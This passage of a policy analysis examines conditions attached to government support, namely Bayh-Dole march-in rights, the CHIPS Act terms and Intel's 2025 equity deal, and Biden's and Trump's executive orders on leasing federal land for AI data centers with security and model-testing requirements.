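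The benefits would have been modest too. One study that GAO reviewed found that only 18 of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were protected solely by federally supported patents. For the others, a competitor with a licence to the federal patents would still be blocked by private ones. By December 2025 NIST had neither finalised the draft nor set a date to finalise it, citing a lack of agreement among agencies and the change of administration. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Trump administration had not rescinded the draft either.

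### The threat to Harvard

On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the department was starting the process of licensing the university's patents to others. The department would also take title to inventions that Harvard had failed to report or claim on time, according to *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB. *March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, lists the alleged breaches as late disclosure, failure to honour the preference for American industry, and failure to put inventions to practical use. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

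The threat to take title was the more credible part of the letter, because Commerce could check for a missed reporting date in its own records and would not have to show that a licence was necessary. But reporting failures are common. GAO had earlier found that some federally supported patents disclose that support wrongly or not at all, so a department that wants to punish a particular university has a good chance of finding a breach. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) quotes a statement from the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, calling for officials to apply oversight evenly.

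In February 2026, six months after the letter, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. Lutnick had meanwhile turned to seeking revenue, arguing in September 2025 that the government should share in the royalties from federally funded university patents. *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026) puts the proposed share at up to 50%. Like the Treasury's warrants, a royalty share would not require the government to prove a breach.

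### Does an unused power change behaviour?

The government has not used march-in rights in 45 years. This suggests that the power has no effect, but the record would look the same if the threat alone always worked. McGarey and Levey, who worked for NIH and its parent department, argued in 1999 that the greatest value of march-in may be the threat of using it. Several people GAO interviewed also valued it as leverage.

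The CellPro case is the best evidence for this view. Hopkins and Baxter made their concessions while the petition was pending, and NIH relied on those concessions in refusing it. But Hopkins and Baxter also faced other pressures. A judge was deciding the terms of the injunction, 37 members of Congress had backed CellPro, and withdrawing the only approved device from cancer patients would have looked terrible. The concessions also protected patients more than they protected CellPro, which had to pay Baxter on its sales and eventually went bankrupt.

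There is little sign that the threat of march-in has held down drug prices. One supporter of march-in told GAO that Xtandi was costing some American patients around $190,000 in 2022. That figure may not be strictly comparable with the 2016 wholesale price, but the two hardly suggest that years of petitions had restrained the company. In the CellPro case, Baxter had reason to fear march-in because NIH accepted in 1997 that losing access to a device could justify it, and kept the case open. After NIH decided in 2004 that price was a matter for Congress, drug companies had little reason to expect the government to act.

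Some owners may have changed their behaviour before anyone petitioned, which a count of petitions would not show. But ordinary contracts can explain much of the good behaviour. A university official told GAO that licences usually set deadlines for developing the product. The official said the university rarely has to remind companies of these deadlines and ends the licence of a company that fails to meet them.

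### A discretionary right over an AI site

March-in rights would probably not apply to a frontier developer that rents federal land, because they cover only inventions made under a federal research agreement. A government could still write a comparable power into a lease, such as a right to inspect the site or suspend AI work there when safety requires it.

Inspection is the easier right to keep in use. If the lease schedules inspections every quarter, officials don't have to accuse the tenant of anything or justify the decision to inspect. A right to inspect only when officials have grounds for concern would encourage the same hesitation that NIH showed.

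Suspension needs a more precise trigger than "necessary to alleviate health or safety needs". A lease could name events, such as releasing a model without the agreed tests or refusing entry to an inspector. The tenant would then know what to avoid, and officials would have less room to excuse a favoured company or pursue a disfavoured one. A developer that has seen the Harvard letter may consider the risk of political retaliation when deciding whether to sign.

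The march-in procedure would be too slow to enforce safety conditions on AI compute. A training run can finish within the nine months the procedure allows, and a dangerous model could be in use long before the last appeal is decided. A suspension would have to take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. To limit the tenant's losses, it could expire after a few weeks unless an independent reviewer extended it. An automatic clawback would not require officials to make a decision, but it would only recover money and could not stop a training run.

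The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency that funded the research decides whether to march in, and that its staff may want industry jobs or be named as inventors on the patents. An agency that leases out land for a data center would have a similar conflict of interest, since it could lose rent or a power plant it wanted if it suspended its tenant. Congress could give the decision to a body with no stake in the lease, though that body would need enough technical staff to recognize a breach.

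## The CHIPS Act: buyback limits, profit sharing and what became of them

Congress wrote some of the conditions on chip factory subsidies into the CHIPS Act, as it had done with march-in rights. The Commerce Department added more when it invited applications in 2023, and its contracts with chipmakers included both. In August 2025 the department released Intel from nearly all the conditions it had added and took about a tenth of the company's shares.

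### What Congress required

Congress set up the chip subsidy programme in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 and amended it in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories and their suppliers. The CHIPS Program Office, part of NIST, runs the programme.

The statute bars a recipient from spending award money on dividends or on buying its own shares, but it may spend other money on them. If a company has set aside $10 billion of its own cash for a factory and then receives a $1 billion grant, it can spend the grant on the factory and use the $1 billion this frees up to buy back shares. The 2020 airline ban, by contrast, covered all buybacks.

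Two further conditions, which officials call guardrails, concern China and other "countries of concern". The first bars a recipient from significantly expanding chip manufacturing there for ten years. The second claws back funding if a recipient knowingly engages in prohibited research or licensing that raises national security concerns, according to Fierce Electronics' *CHIPS Act app process kicks off for $52B in federal grants, loans*. The department settled the details in a September 2023 regulation.

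The law also lets the government recover money from late projects. If a factory misses the target dates in its award, it can recover a growing share of the money, up to the full amount, according to NIST's fact sheet *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023).

Finally, Congress made some social commitments a condition of eligibility. An applicant had to commit to investing in workers and the community, arrange training with local colleges, and have a strategy for finding its workforce. It also needed an offer of support from a state or local government.

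### What the Commerce Department added

The department published its terms on February 28, 2023, in NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the notice that invited companies to apply. Any company that received more than $150 million in grants would have to share part of its profits above an agreed level, an arrangement known as upside sharing. It would also have to submit a plan for giving factory and construction workers access to child care, which it could provide through subsidies or agreements with existing providers instead of building a nursery.

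The department required every applicant to disclose its plans for stock buybacks over the next five years, and the office would favour those that promised not to make any. The notice also encouraged project labour agreements with construction unions. Applicants without one had to submit a plan for avoiding interruptions to the work.

Officials had some trouble telling the conditions set by the statute from those the Commerce Department had added. In April 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked her staff to check a list of requirements before a congressional hearing. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), a free-market advocacy group, has published the replies. Michael Schmidt, who ran the CHIPS Program Office, told her that the most notable omission from her list of statutory requirements was the duty to pay construction workers locally prevailing wages. He classed the workforce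 plan as statutory, and upside sharing and the child care plan as the department's own.

The legal case for upside sharing was fairly direct, since the statute allows the department to require payments "as a condition for receiving" support. The case for requiring child care was less direct: Congress required commitments to workers and to economically disadvantaged people, the department could elaborate on those commitments, and workers with children need care to take the jobs. According to the news report *US to require companies winning chipmaking subsidies to share excess profits*, Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, thought both provisions went beyond the authority Congress had granted. *CHIPS Act*, a briefing from GM, mentions that the carmaker was seeking clarity about the department's authority to require child care.

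A company that disliked these terms could still claim a federal investment tax credit for its chip factory. The Internal Revenue Service administers the credit, which does not require profit sharing or a child care plan. In the acceptance rule, the credit is part of A. The department expected most grants to cover only 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, so a company would gain from accepting its conditions only if they cost less than that additional money was worth.

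### How profit sharing worked

Each applicant gave the department a financial forecast for its factory, which helped determine the size of the grant. Upside sharing then compared the factory's actual results with an agreed threshold. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), the contract for its award, sets out the calculation, though the published copy blacks out the percentages. For each year after a project breaks even, Intel would owe

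s × (F − T) − P

F is the project's cumulative free cash flow, meaning the cash it has generated since it began, after operating and investment costs but before debt payments. T is the threshold for that year, s is the government's share, and P is what Intel has already paid under the clause. Intel owes nothing if F is at or below T. Total payments can't exceed 75% of the grant money the government has paid out and not clawed back.

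In this example, a project receives a $1.5 billion grant, the maximum for Intel's Ohio factory. The threshold stays at $10 billion and the government's share is 20%, both invented numbers. The cap is 75% of the grant, or $1.125 billion.

| Year | Cumulative cash flow | 20% of the excess over $10 billion | Already paid | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 billion | None | None | None |
| 2 | $12 billion | $0.4 billion | None | $0.4 billion |
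| 3 | $14 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.325 billion, because of the cap |

By the fourth year the project has earned $8 billion more than the threshold, and the government has received about 14% of that. The government will receive nothing more, so it will not recover the whole grant, however well the factory does.

The condition has a low expected cost for a company at the time of signing. If Intel had thought it had a one-in-five chance of reaching the cap, the expected cost would have been $225 million, or 15% of the grant, and less after discounting for the years before any payment was due. A company that expected only to meet its forecast would have expected to pay nothing.

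The department also hoped that upside sharing would encourage applicants to forecast more honestly. An applicant might understate its future cash flow to look needier and win a larger grant. In the example, understating it by $2 billion would lower the threshold by the same amount and add $400 million to what the company later owed. The cap weakens the incentive to be honest, because a company that expects to reach it anyway loses little by understating its cash flow further.

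A company could also reduce its payments by charging more of its shared costs to the subsidised factory. The contract therefore required Intel to report changes in how it allocated costs and to have its accountant certify each year's calculation. The accounting would be harder for a data center, because the building's own cash flow is mostly rent and the developer that trains models there earns its profits elsewhere.

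### What Intel signed

Intel (2024) announced preliminary terms for about $8.5 billion in March 2024. The final contract, dated November 25, was for up to $7.865 billion: $3.94 billion for projects in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for training workers. The Congressional Research Service counts $30.7 billion in awards to 19 companies by January 2025, so Intel's award was about a quarter of the total.

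The contract departed from the 2023 notice by setting upside-sharing percentages for Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico but none for Oregon, although the Oregon award was more than twelve times the $150 million threshold. The notice had allowed for exceptions. Perhaps the parties saw little point in separating the cash flow of a project that modernised six existing factories, but the contract doesn't give a reason.

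The department would pay only when Intel reached agreed milestones. According to Tech Monitor, these included completing buildings, advancing its manufacturing technology, producing wafers and signing outside customers. Tech Monitor also lists a commitment to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States between 2024 and 2028. Intel had to return money if a project was not complete by its deadline.

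Federal officials could visit and audit the factories on reasonable notice. Intel did not have to show them competitively sensitive information, such as its manufacturing recipes, and outside consultants had to accept its confidentiality terms. Those limits are reasonable when an auditor only needs to check that a factory exists and that its costs are genuine, but they would defeat a clause on AI safety testing, because a tester needs access to what a developer regards as trade secrets.

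The contract also said that if someone else took control of Intel or its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the deal would satisfy the contract's safe harbour only if the business kept trying to finish the factories. Intel and the foundry together would also have to keep spending at least $5 billion a year on research in the United States until mid-2031 or until every project was complete. A government that wants a safety duty to survive the sale of a data center could use similar language, if the developer itself has signed.

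### Did the conditions slow construction?

The best-known criticism came from Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, who argued in April 2023 that the administration was trying to serve too many goals with a single subsidy. Lucas similarly accused the department of neglecting the urgent need for chips in favour of a labour agenda. Both complaints concern delay, one of the costs in the acceptance rule.

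Intel's award took nearly 21 months from the notice to the signed contract, but part of that time passed before Intel had finished applying. The office began accepting applications for the most advanced factories on March 31, 2023, and Intel submitted the first of its four on July 18 and the last on September 22. Preliminary terms followed six months after the last application, and the final contract eight months after that.

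Those dates can't show how much of the delay came from child care plans or profit sharing. During the final stage the department also reviewed each project's national security risks, finances and environmental effects. It would have needed a detailed financial forecast even without profit sharing, because it was trying to pay the smallest grant that would get each factory built. Congress itself had required the workforce strategy and the community commitments. Still, every additional document takes time to write and review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists a change in the eligibility criteria among the ways Congress could speed up reviews. The department made a small concession in 2024 by dropping a 21-day wait between a company's first statement of interest and its application.

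A slow award also did not necessarily delay construction. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), a company could apply for a project already under construction if the money would make it meaningfully larger, faster or more technically ambitious. By August 2025, Intel had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, while the government had paid it only about $2.2 billion. However, nobody can know how fast Intel would have built if it had received the money sooner.

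The same guidance may itself have caused some delay. Applicants had to show that federal money would lead to investment that would not otherwise happen. A company that started building early would have found this harder to show, so it had a reason to wait. The requirement followed from the purpose of the statute, and removing the social conditions would not have changed it.

Based on the available evidence, the conditions probably delayed the awards somewhat, but showing that they seriously delayed factories would require comparing similar projects with and without them. The investment tax credit might make that comparison possible, since it supported factories without the department's terms.

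### The August 2025 deal

President Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump said he suggested a 10% stake to Tan and that Tan agreed, according to CBS News.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a report to investors, gives the terms. The government would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the 2024 award without waiting for Intel to meet the milestones. It would pay another $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate programme to make chips for the Defense Department. In return for this $8.87 billion, which it had expected to receive as grants, Intel would issue up to 433 million shares at about $20 each, below the market price.

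Intel (2025) announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received would also end, "to create permanency of capital". Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 only partly confirms this. The milestones, profit sharing and most workforce terms are gone, but the limits on foreign expansion, on joint research and licensing, and on spending award money on buybacks remain, and a breach could still require Intel to repay some or all of the money. The surviving duties include neither the $35 billion research commitment nor a general promise to refrain from buybacks.

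Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025) keeps the clawback for unfinished projects in name only, because it changes what counts as completion. A project is now complete once Intel's total spending across all its projects reaches the maximum award of $7.865 billion, and Intel certified that it had already spent that much. On a plain reading, the Ohio factory became complete under the contract on the day the amendment took effect, whether or not it could produce chips.

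The amendment keeps Intel's statutory commitments to workers and the community, but breaking them counts as a default only during the "period of performance", which now ends earlier, when the projects are complete. Intel can also move grant money between projects, as long as no project receives more than $3 billion, so money the department had set aside for Ohio can pay for work in Arizona.

| Condition | Who wrote it | After August 2025 |
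|---|---|---|
| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Congress | Remains |
| Ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern | Congress | Remains |
| Repayment for prohibited research or licensing | Congress | Remains |
| Repayment for unfinished projects | Congress | Remains, but spending already meets the new test |
| Commitments to workers and the community | Congress | Remain until the new test is met |
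| Profit sharing | Commerce Department | Removed |
| Payment only at milestones | Commerce Department | Removed |
| Workforce terms beyond those in the law | Commerce Department | Removed |

With this one company, the department removed the terms it had written itself. It kept the clauses Congress had written but made two of them easy to satisfy. In 2023, officials had classed clawbacks as explicit in the statute, which may be why the amendment redefined completion instead of deleting the clause. An agency that added safety testing to a loan or a land lease on its own initiative could remove it just as easily. Congress could protect the duty better by writing it into statute, but the statute would also have to define the important terms, such as what counts as a test and when the duty ends.

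The signed contract did not protect either side from a change of policy. The department could drop the profit-sharing clause because Intel was happy to lose it. Intel had a signed agreement for grants but still ended up selling shares to a government that could harm it in other ways.

### Shares in place of conditions

The exchange has so far worked out very well financially for the government. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in 2026 valued the 9.9% stake at up to $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after a sharp fall in the share price. Upside sharing would have brought in at most about $4.5 billion, because payments were capped and the three sets of projects with a percentage in the formula had awards of $5.94 billion. Reaching that limit would have required every factory to greatly exceed its forecast.

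That comparison relies on hindsight, since Intel's shares could have fallen. Upside sharing also depended on the subsidised factories, while the value of the shares depends on the whole company and on how investors feel about chipmakers. And the government could have taken shares without giving up the milestones. The 2008 bank rescue, for example, combined warrants with limits on dividends and pay.

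The stake gives the government almost no influence over Intel. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must generally vote as the board recommends. Some proposals would extend such stakes to AI companies. On the same terms, a stake in a frontier developer would give the public a share of the profits but no say over how the company tests or secures its models.

The deal does add one new condition, through warrants. The government may buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business within five years. At a share price of $50, selling control of the foundry would cost Intel's other shareholders about $7.2 billion. Unlike the banks' warrants, these penalize a specific act. They also have an advantage over a clawback, because the government does not have to recover any money. An AI developer could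 issue similar warrants that the government could exercise if the developer released a model without the agreed tests, but the trigger would need to be as easy to verify as a 51% holding.

In another concession, Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released to the government as Intel receives Secure Enclave payments. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still receives half of the remaining shares without paying for them.

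Since the Intel deal, the department has made equity a regular part of its chip subsidies. It finalised a $150 million investment in the laser maker xLight in June 2026 and later announced $389 million for four companies, including the fusion developers Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems. It has also committed $1 billion to IBM for a factory that would make quantum chips. In 2026, GlobalFoundries, whose earlier award was worth up to $1.575 billion according to NIST, announced an agreement that gives the government a roughly 2% stake.

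The legality of these stakes remains uncertain. Lucas objected in 2023 that Congress never authorised the department to take a share of profits, and the department has since taken ownership stakes in companies without a new law. Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transaction unauthorised and void. Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, have signalled that they want to investigate the government's holdings. They could also try to bring conditions back through legislation, because the purchase agreement lets the department change the terms without Intel's consent to comply with a future federal law.

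## Executive Order 14141: federal land in exchange for security and safety testing

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for the largest AI data centers. Companies that leased the land would have to secure their models against theft and help government scientists test them for dangerous abilities. The order is the closest the United States has come to requiring safety measures in exchange for supporting AI compute. But Congress had not written these conditions into law, nor the child care and profit-sharing terms for chipmakers, and President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025.

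### The offer

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told each department to find, "if possible", at least three sites for frontier AI data centers, meaning ones that could develop models roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. The departments had until February 28 to identify the sites and until March 31 to open a public competition, which would close within 30 days. They would announce the winners by June 30. Agencies would aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, so that building could start by January 1, 2026, and the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

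Tenants would pay fair market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new power plants, transmission lines and the eventual dismantling of the site. The benefit to them was speed. The departments would favour sites close to high-voltage lines and assign staff to handle the permits. The Defense Department would lead a general environmental review of AI data centers, which later reviews of individual sites could build on. The Energy Department would work with grid operators to extend connections by the end of 2027. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser quoted in Insurance Journal, expected leading developers to want data centers of up to five gigawatts by around 2028, more than three times the capacity planned at Saline Township in Michigan. A site with good transmission could be very valuable to a company looking for that much power, even at full rent.

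Every deadline fell after Trump's inauguration on January 20, so Biden's officials would not write any of the leases. The order also set the same deadline, June 30, for choosing winners and for working out how they could lease the land. Bidders would have known the conditions in outline but might not have known how much the conditions would cost them. The government might have settled the details only after the competition, when it had less bargaining power.

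### The lease terms

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the leases. Clause (iv) would require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, protecting model weights as well as buildings and equipment. NIST would choose from existing standards together with its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Meanwhile, AISI would write new security guidelines for training frontier models. This duty was soft-coded, in Bulfone and colleagues' sense. It could improve as AISI learned more, but a company signing early would not know how strict it might become.

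Section 4(i) separately required the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year to protect the computing hardware on its sites. The Energy Department would impose essentially the same rules on its own land. These regulations would carry the only penalties mentioned in the order.

Clause (vi) would have required tenants to report who financed the data center and the models running in it, and to limit the involvement of any investor whom either secretary considered a national security concern. The clause set no criteria for this, whereas the CHIPS Act's guardrails apply to named "countries of concern". A company could have agreed to the term and later found that the department objected to one of its main shareholders.

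Clause (vii) gave officials a right to buy access to tenants' models for national security, including military and intelligence work. A developer that objects to such uses would probably have found this harder to accept than safety testing. Tenants would have to offer access on terms "at least no less favorable than current market rates", which presumably means that the government would never pay more than other customers. The clause also required tenants to take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security.

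Clause (viii) required operators to develop plans for offering start-ups and small firms any computing capacity that they had not dedicated to frontier training or allocated under another provision. Operators decided how much to dedicate to training, so one that dedicated all its capacity could have complied without offering any. A rule that reserved a fixed share of capacity would have avoided this problem. An early commentary by Will LaRivee for the think tank Atlantic Council (2025) describes the clause as directing companies to make unused capacity available, but the text requires only a plan.

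Clause (x) would have helped the chip factories that the government was already subsidising. Developers that owned and operated data centers on federal land could either buy an "appropriate share", by value, of their most advanced chips from US factories or write a plan for qualifying US-made chips for use in their data centers, subject to the department's approval. Officials would set the share case by case, according to Insurance Journal.

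The remaining terms covered construction dates, costs and electricity. Clause (ii), probably the most expensive of the ten, required enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour. A company that bought enough solar power to equal its yearly use would not have complied, because solar panels produce nothing at night. It would have needed batteries, or a source such as nuclear or geothermal power.

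All of these costs count toward the same limit in the acceptance rule, C < V − A. Suppose, with invented figures, that a federal site is worth $300 million more to a developer than its best private alternative. If hourly clean power costs an extra $200 million and US-made chips an extra $50 million, the developer will refuse the site unless all the other terms cost it less than $50 million in total. A government that also requires clean power can therefore lose a developer that would have accepted safety testing alone.

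### What the testing agreement left out

Clause (v) required companies that owned or operated a frontier data center on federal land to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models". This work was meant to assess national security risks and other significant risks. The clause covered models that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a company could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and only running it on federal land.

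However, the order did not require companies to pass a test or give anyone the power to delay a release. If AISI had found that a model gave real help to people building biological weapons, the developer could still have released it the next day without breaching the lease terms Biden listed. The order also set no date for testing, no minimum level of access for the testers and no duty to publish the results.

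The form of the agreement was also weak. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate, and many are not legally binding. A tenant that refused to sign would have broken its lease, but a tenant that signed and then showed AISI very little might not have. Unless the departments wrote something stronger into the lease, the expected loss from giving AISI poor access (p × L in the compliance rule p × L > K) would have been close to zero.

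The company that signed the agreement might also not have been the one that developed the models. The order defined the "non-Federal parties" who owed these duties as the private companies that contracted with the two departments, and it allowed a data center's owner and operator to be different companies. On a campus like the one at Abilene, the department's tenant might have been the builder, Crusoe. The agreement would have covered OpenAI's models as long as they ran there, but Crusoe could not have handed them over. The departments could have solved this by requiring the developer to sign too. They would have known which company to ask, because bidders had to describe the training planned for the site.

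There is still a reasonable case for the clause. Testing without a veto takes up some staff time and requires a developer to share some secrets, but it doesn't threaten a product launch. A power to stop releases would have raised C sharply, since a few months' delay to a major model could easily cost more than a federal site saved. Officials who learned of a dangerous ability early could also have warned the agencies that would have to deal with it. Chhabra told reporters that existing systems already posed significant risks in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and in cyberattacks. If the government's main problem was that it didn't know what the models could do, a cooperative agreement was a sensible first step.

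### What the departments could omit

Biden told the two secretaries to require the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and with the needs of defence, security or the public interest. He had to limit the order to their existing powers, because a president can't give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, but he chose to add the public-interest exception. A secretary who believed that safety testing slowed American companies down could have used it to leave clause (v) out of every lease and still claimed to be following the order.

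The order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the United States, so nobody outside the government could have forced it to restore the terms. Such disclaimers are standard in executive orders, but they matter more when an order's conditions protect the general public, because no third party had standing under this order to object if the tenant and the department both wanted to drop testing.

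Labour standards had an even weaker position. The order treats them as a general principle and as the subject of a plan that bidders would submit and the departments would weigh when choosing winners. A department could have made a winning bidder's plan a contract term, but Biden did not list it among the terms to require. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, published a summary of the White House's account that lists prevailing wages and high labour standards among the obligations of a lease. ENR's *Biden Signs Order Directing AI Data Center Construction on Federal Land*, from the construction trade press, describes them more accurately as something developers would have to plan for.

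### Reactions in January 2025

Environmental groups disagreed about whether conditions made the support acceptable. In Friends of the Earth's *Biden Administration's Move to Expand Data Centers for AI*, Karen Orenstein, who directs the group's climate and energy justice programme, called the decision to fast-track data centers unwise and predicted that their demand for power would prolong fossil fuel use. In a joint statement, *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025), Environment America and the consumer group U.S. PIRG welcomed the clean power requirement and the rule that developers pay for grid upgrades, and urged the next administration to keep those safeguards. None of the three groups commented on model testing.

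LaRivee approved of the testing clause, which made data center owners work with AISI, and argued that the order deserved to survive, though he expected that Trump might amend it to reduce the focus on AI safety and clean energy. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warns that the criteria for bidders could favour big technology companies, which can afford to comply, and that the extra burdens could discourage private investment altogether. To help smaller firms, the order told the departments to choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified group applied and the secretaries thought it would serve the public interest, but this would not have made hourly clean power any cheaper for them.

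Government Technology reported that OpenAI and others had spent months urging the Biden administration to accommodate enormous investments in data centers and power, and that OpenAI had proposed five-gigawatt campuses. The law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) suggested that interested companies consider gathering information for their bids as soon as the government announced the sites, because they would have little time to apply. It also warned that the timetable assumed the incoming administration would not repeal or modify the order.

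Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) noted that the order mentions "clean power" a dozen times and that the Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's AI policies. But Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans said the plan matched some of their own goals.

### Trump keeps the land

The day after Trump's inauguration, a reporter asked him whether he would rescind the order, and he answered, "no, I wouldn't do that." Later that week he told reporters that he would like to see federal land opened up for data centers, according to Shivaram (2025). He left the order in force for six months, but his officials soon stopped following its conditions.

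The Energy Department published its plans in April 2025, a week after the deadline for opening a competition. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and kept Biden's dates, with construction starting by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It cited Trump's January order on American leadership in AI as its policy basis, although Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traced the idea to Biden's order.

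The document asked companies for their views and expressly did not invite bids. Among possible lease terms, the department repeated Biden's requirement that companies bear all the costs. The document did not mention security standards for model weights or agreements with AISI, and it mentioned cybersecurity only as a challenge on which companies might comment. It replaced the duty to plan for sharing spare computing capacity with a question about whether companies might share some with researchers. Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025) points out that the department also no longer required clean power.

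A request for information does not determine what a lease will contain, so the department could in principle have restored the missing terms later. Still, the episode shows how little an executive order binds officials who answer to a different president. Biden's order was legally in force, but the qualifiers in section 4(h) let the department ignore most of its conditions without violating it.

### The July 2025 order

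Trump's July 23 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revokes Biden's in a single sentence. The two orders offer similar support but attach very different conditions to it.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | Data centers able to develop frontier models | AI data centers adding more than 100 megawatts of load, and the power plants, chips and equipment they need |
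| Land | Defense and Energy sites, through open competition | Defense, Energy and Interior sites; only Defense must lease competitively |
| Money | Agencies check whether existing loan programmes could help | Commerce launches an initiative that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Permits | Goal of issuing all permits by the end of 2025 | New exemptions from environmental review |
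| Costs | Tenant pays everything, including fair market rent | No general rule |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No clean power rule |
| Security of model weights | Standards that NIST and AISI choose | None |
| Model testing | Agreement with AISI | None |
| Investors | Reports, and limits on national security grounds | None |
| Government access to models | For national security, at market terms or better | None |
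| Spare computing capacity | Plans to offer it to small firms | None |
| US-made chips | Buy a share, or plan to qualify them | No duty to buy |

The change is clearest for chips. Biden wanted data center developers to buy from American chip factories. Trump's order lets developers buy chips wherever they like. It also makes chip factories themselves eligible for support, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

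Under Trump's order, a project can qualify for support because it protects national security, and the Defense Department must consider the protection of its bases when it leases land. Neither provision requires a tenant to protect its model weights. But the order does not forbid security or testing conditions, so each department can still put them into its own leases if it has the legal authority and bidders will accept them.

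In the acceptance rule, the July order raised V by offering possible federal money and cut C by dropping the conditions. Without the power and chip terms, the developer in the earlier example could have accepted security and testing duties costing up to $300 million instead of $50 million. The order therefore made safety conditions easier to impose, but the administration no longer required them. A government that objected only to the cost of clean power could have kept clauses (iv) and (v). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) interprets the revocation as a shift to a more aggressive AI development strategy, and the clauses that Trump dropped support that reading.

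### Whether anyone signed

Almost certainly, no company signed a lease under Biden's order. This is an inference from the dates, since a company first had to win a competition and neither department seems to have held one before the order was revoked on July 23. The Energy Department named four sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, the day after the revocation, as Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) still expected the department to invite proposals later that year. In March 2026, Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) described the department's leases as something companies would have to negotiate.

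The Defense Department's dates support the same conclusion. The Air Force invited proposals for land on five bases on October 15, 2025. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* presents the plan as a response to two of Trump's orders and does not mention Biden's. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* called the plan the Defense Department's first concrete step under Trump's July order.

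The government withdrew the offer before any company had to decide whether to bid, so the order provides no direct evidence that frontier developers would have accepted testing in exchange for land. Their enthusiasm in January 2025 was about the sites and committed them to nothing. The lack of leases is not evidence that the conditions put companies off either.

An earlier start might have produced a clearer answer. If Biden had signed the order in January 2024 and the departments had kept to the same timetable, they would have chosen winners by June and could have signed leases before Trump took office. The new administration could still have released those tenants from the testing requirement, as it later released Intel from profit sharing. But it would have had to amend each lease, and a tenant that had already built its data center to AISI's security standards would have had less reason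 to ask for a release.

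## Security, vetting and ownership terms on federal land since 2025

President Trump's July 2025 order let each department set its own terms for tenants. The Army and the Air Force have since offered land for data centers at 16 bases. Their terms include strict rules on who owns a project, who supplies it, and what happens to the base in a blackout, but do not appear to cover what the AI models on the site can do.

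### The Army's terms of November 2026

The Army's request for proposals of November 19, 2026, covers nine bases. The Army will not evaluate a bid unless the developer offers to supply the base with power within one hour of any grid outage and for at least 14 days. It prefers bids that offer up to 90 days. According to Holland & Knight, the plant must be able to run cut off from the grid, switch over automatically and shed other customers' load. The developer must prove this by the time the plant starts commercial operation, and the Army requires tests at least once a year.

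Supplying a base with power during an outage costs a developer fairly little if it is building a power plant anyway. If a base needs 30 megawatts and the developer builds a 500-megawatt plant for its data center, the developer must divert 6% of the plant's output during an outage. Most of the plant's cost is not part of C in the acceptance rule, C < V − A, because the developer needs the plant for its own business.

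The condition is also easy to enforce because a test shows clearly whether power is restored within the hour. Testing every year reveals faults before an emergency. A clause on testing AI models could also require yearly tests, though the two sides would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a pass.

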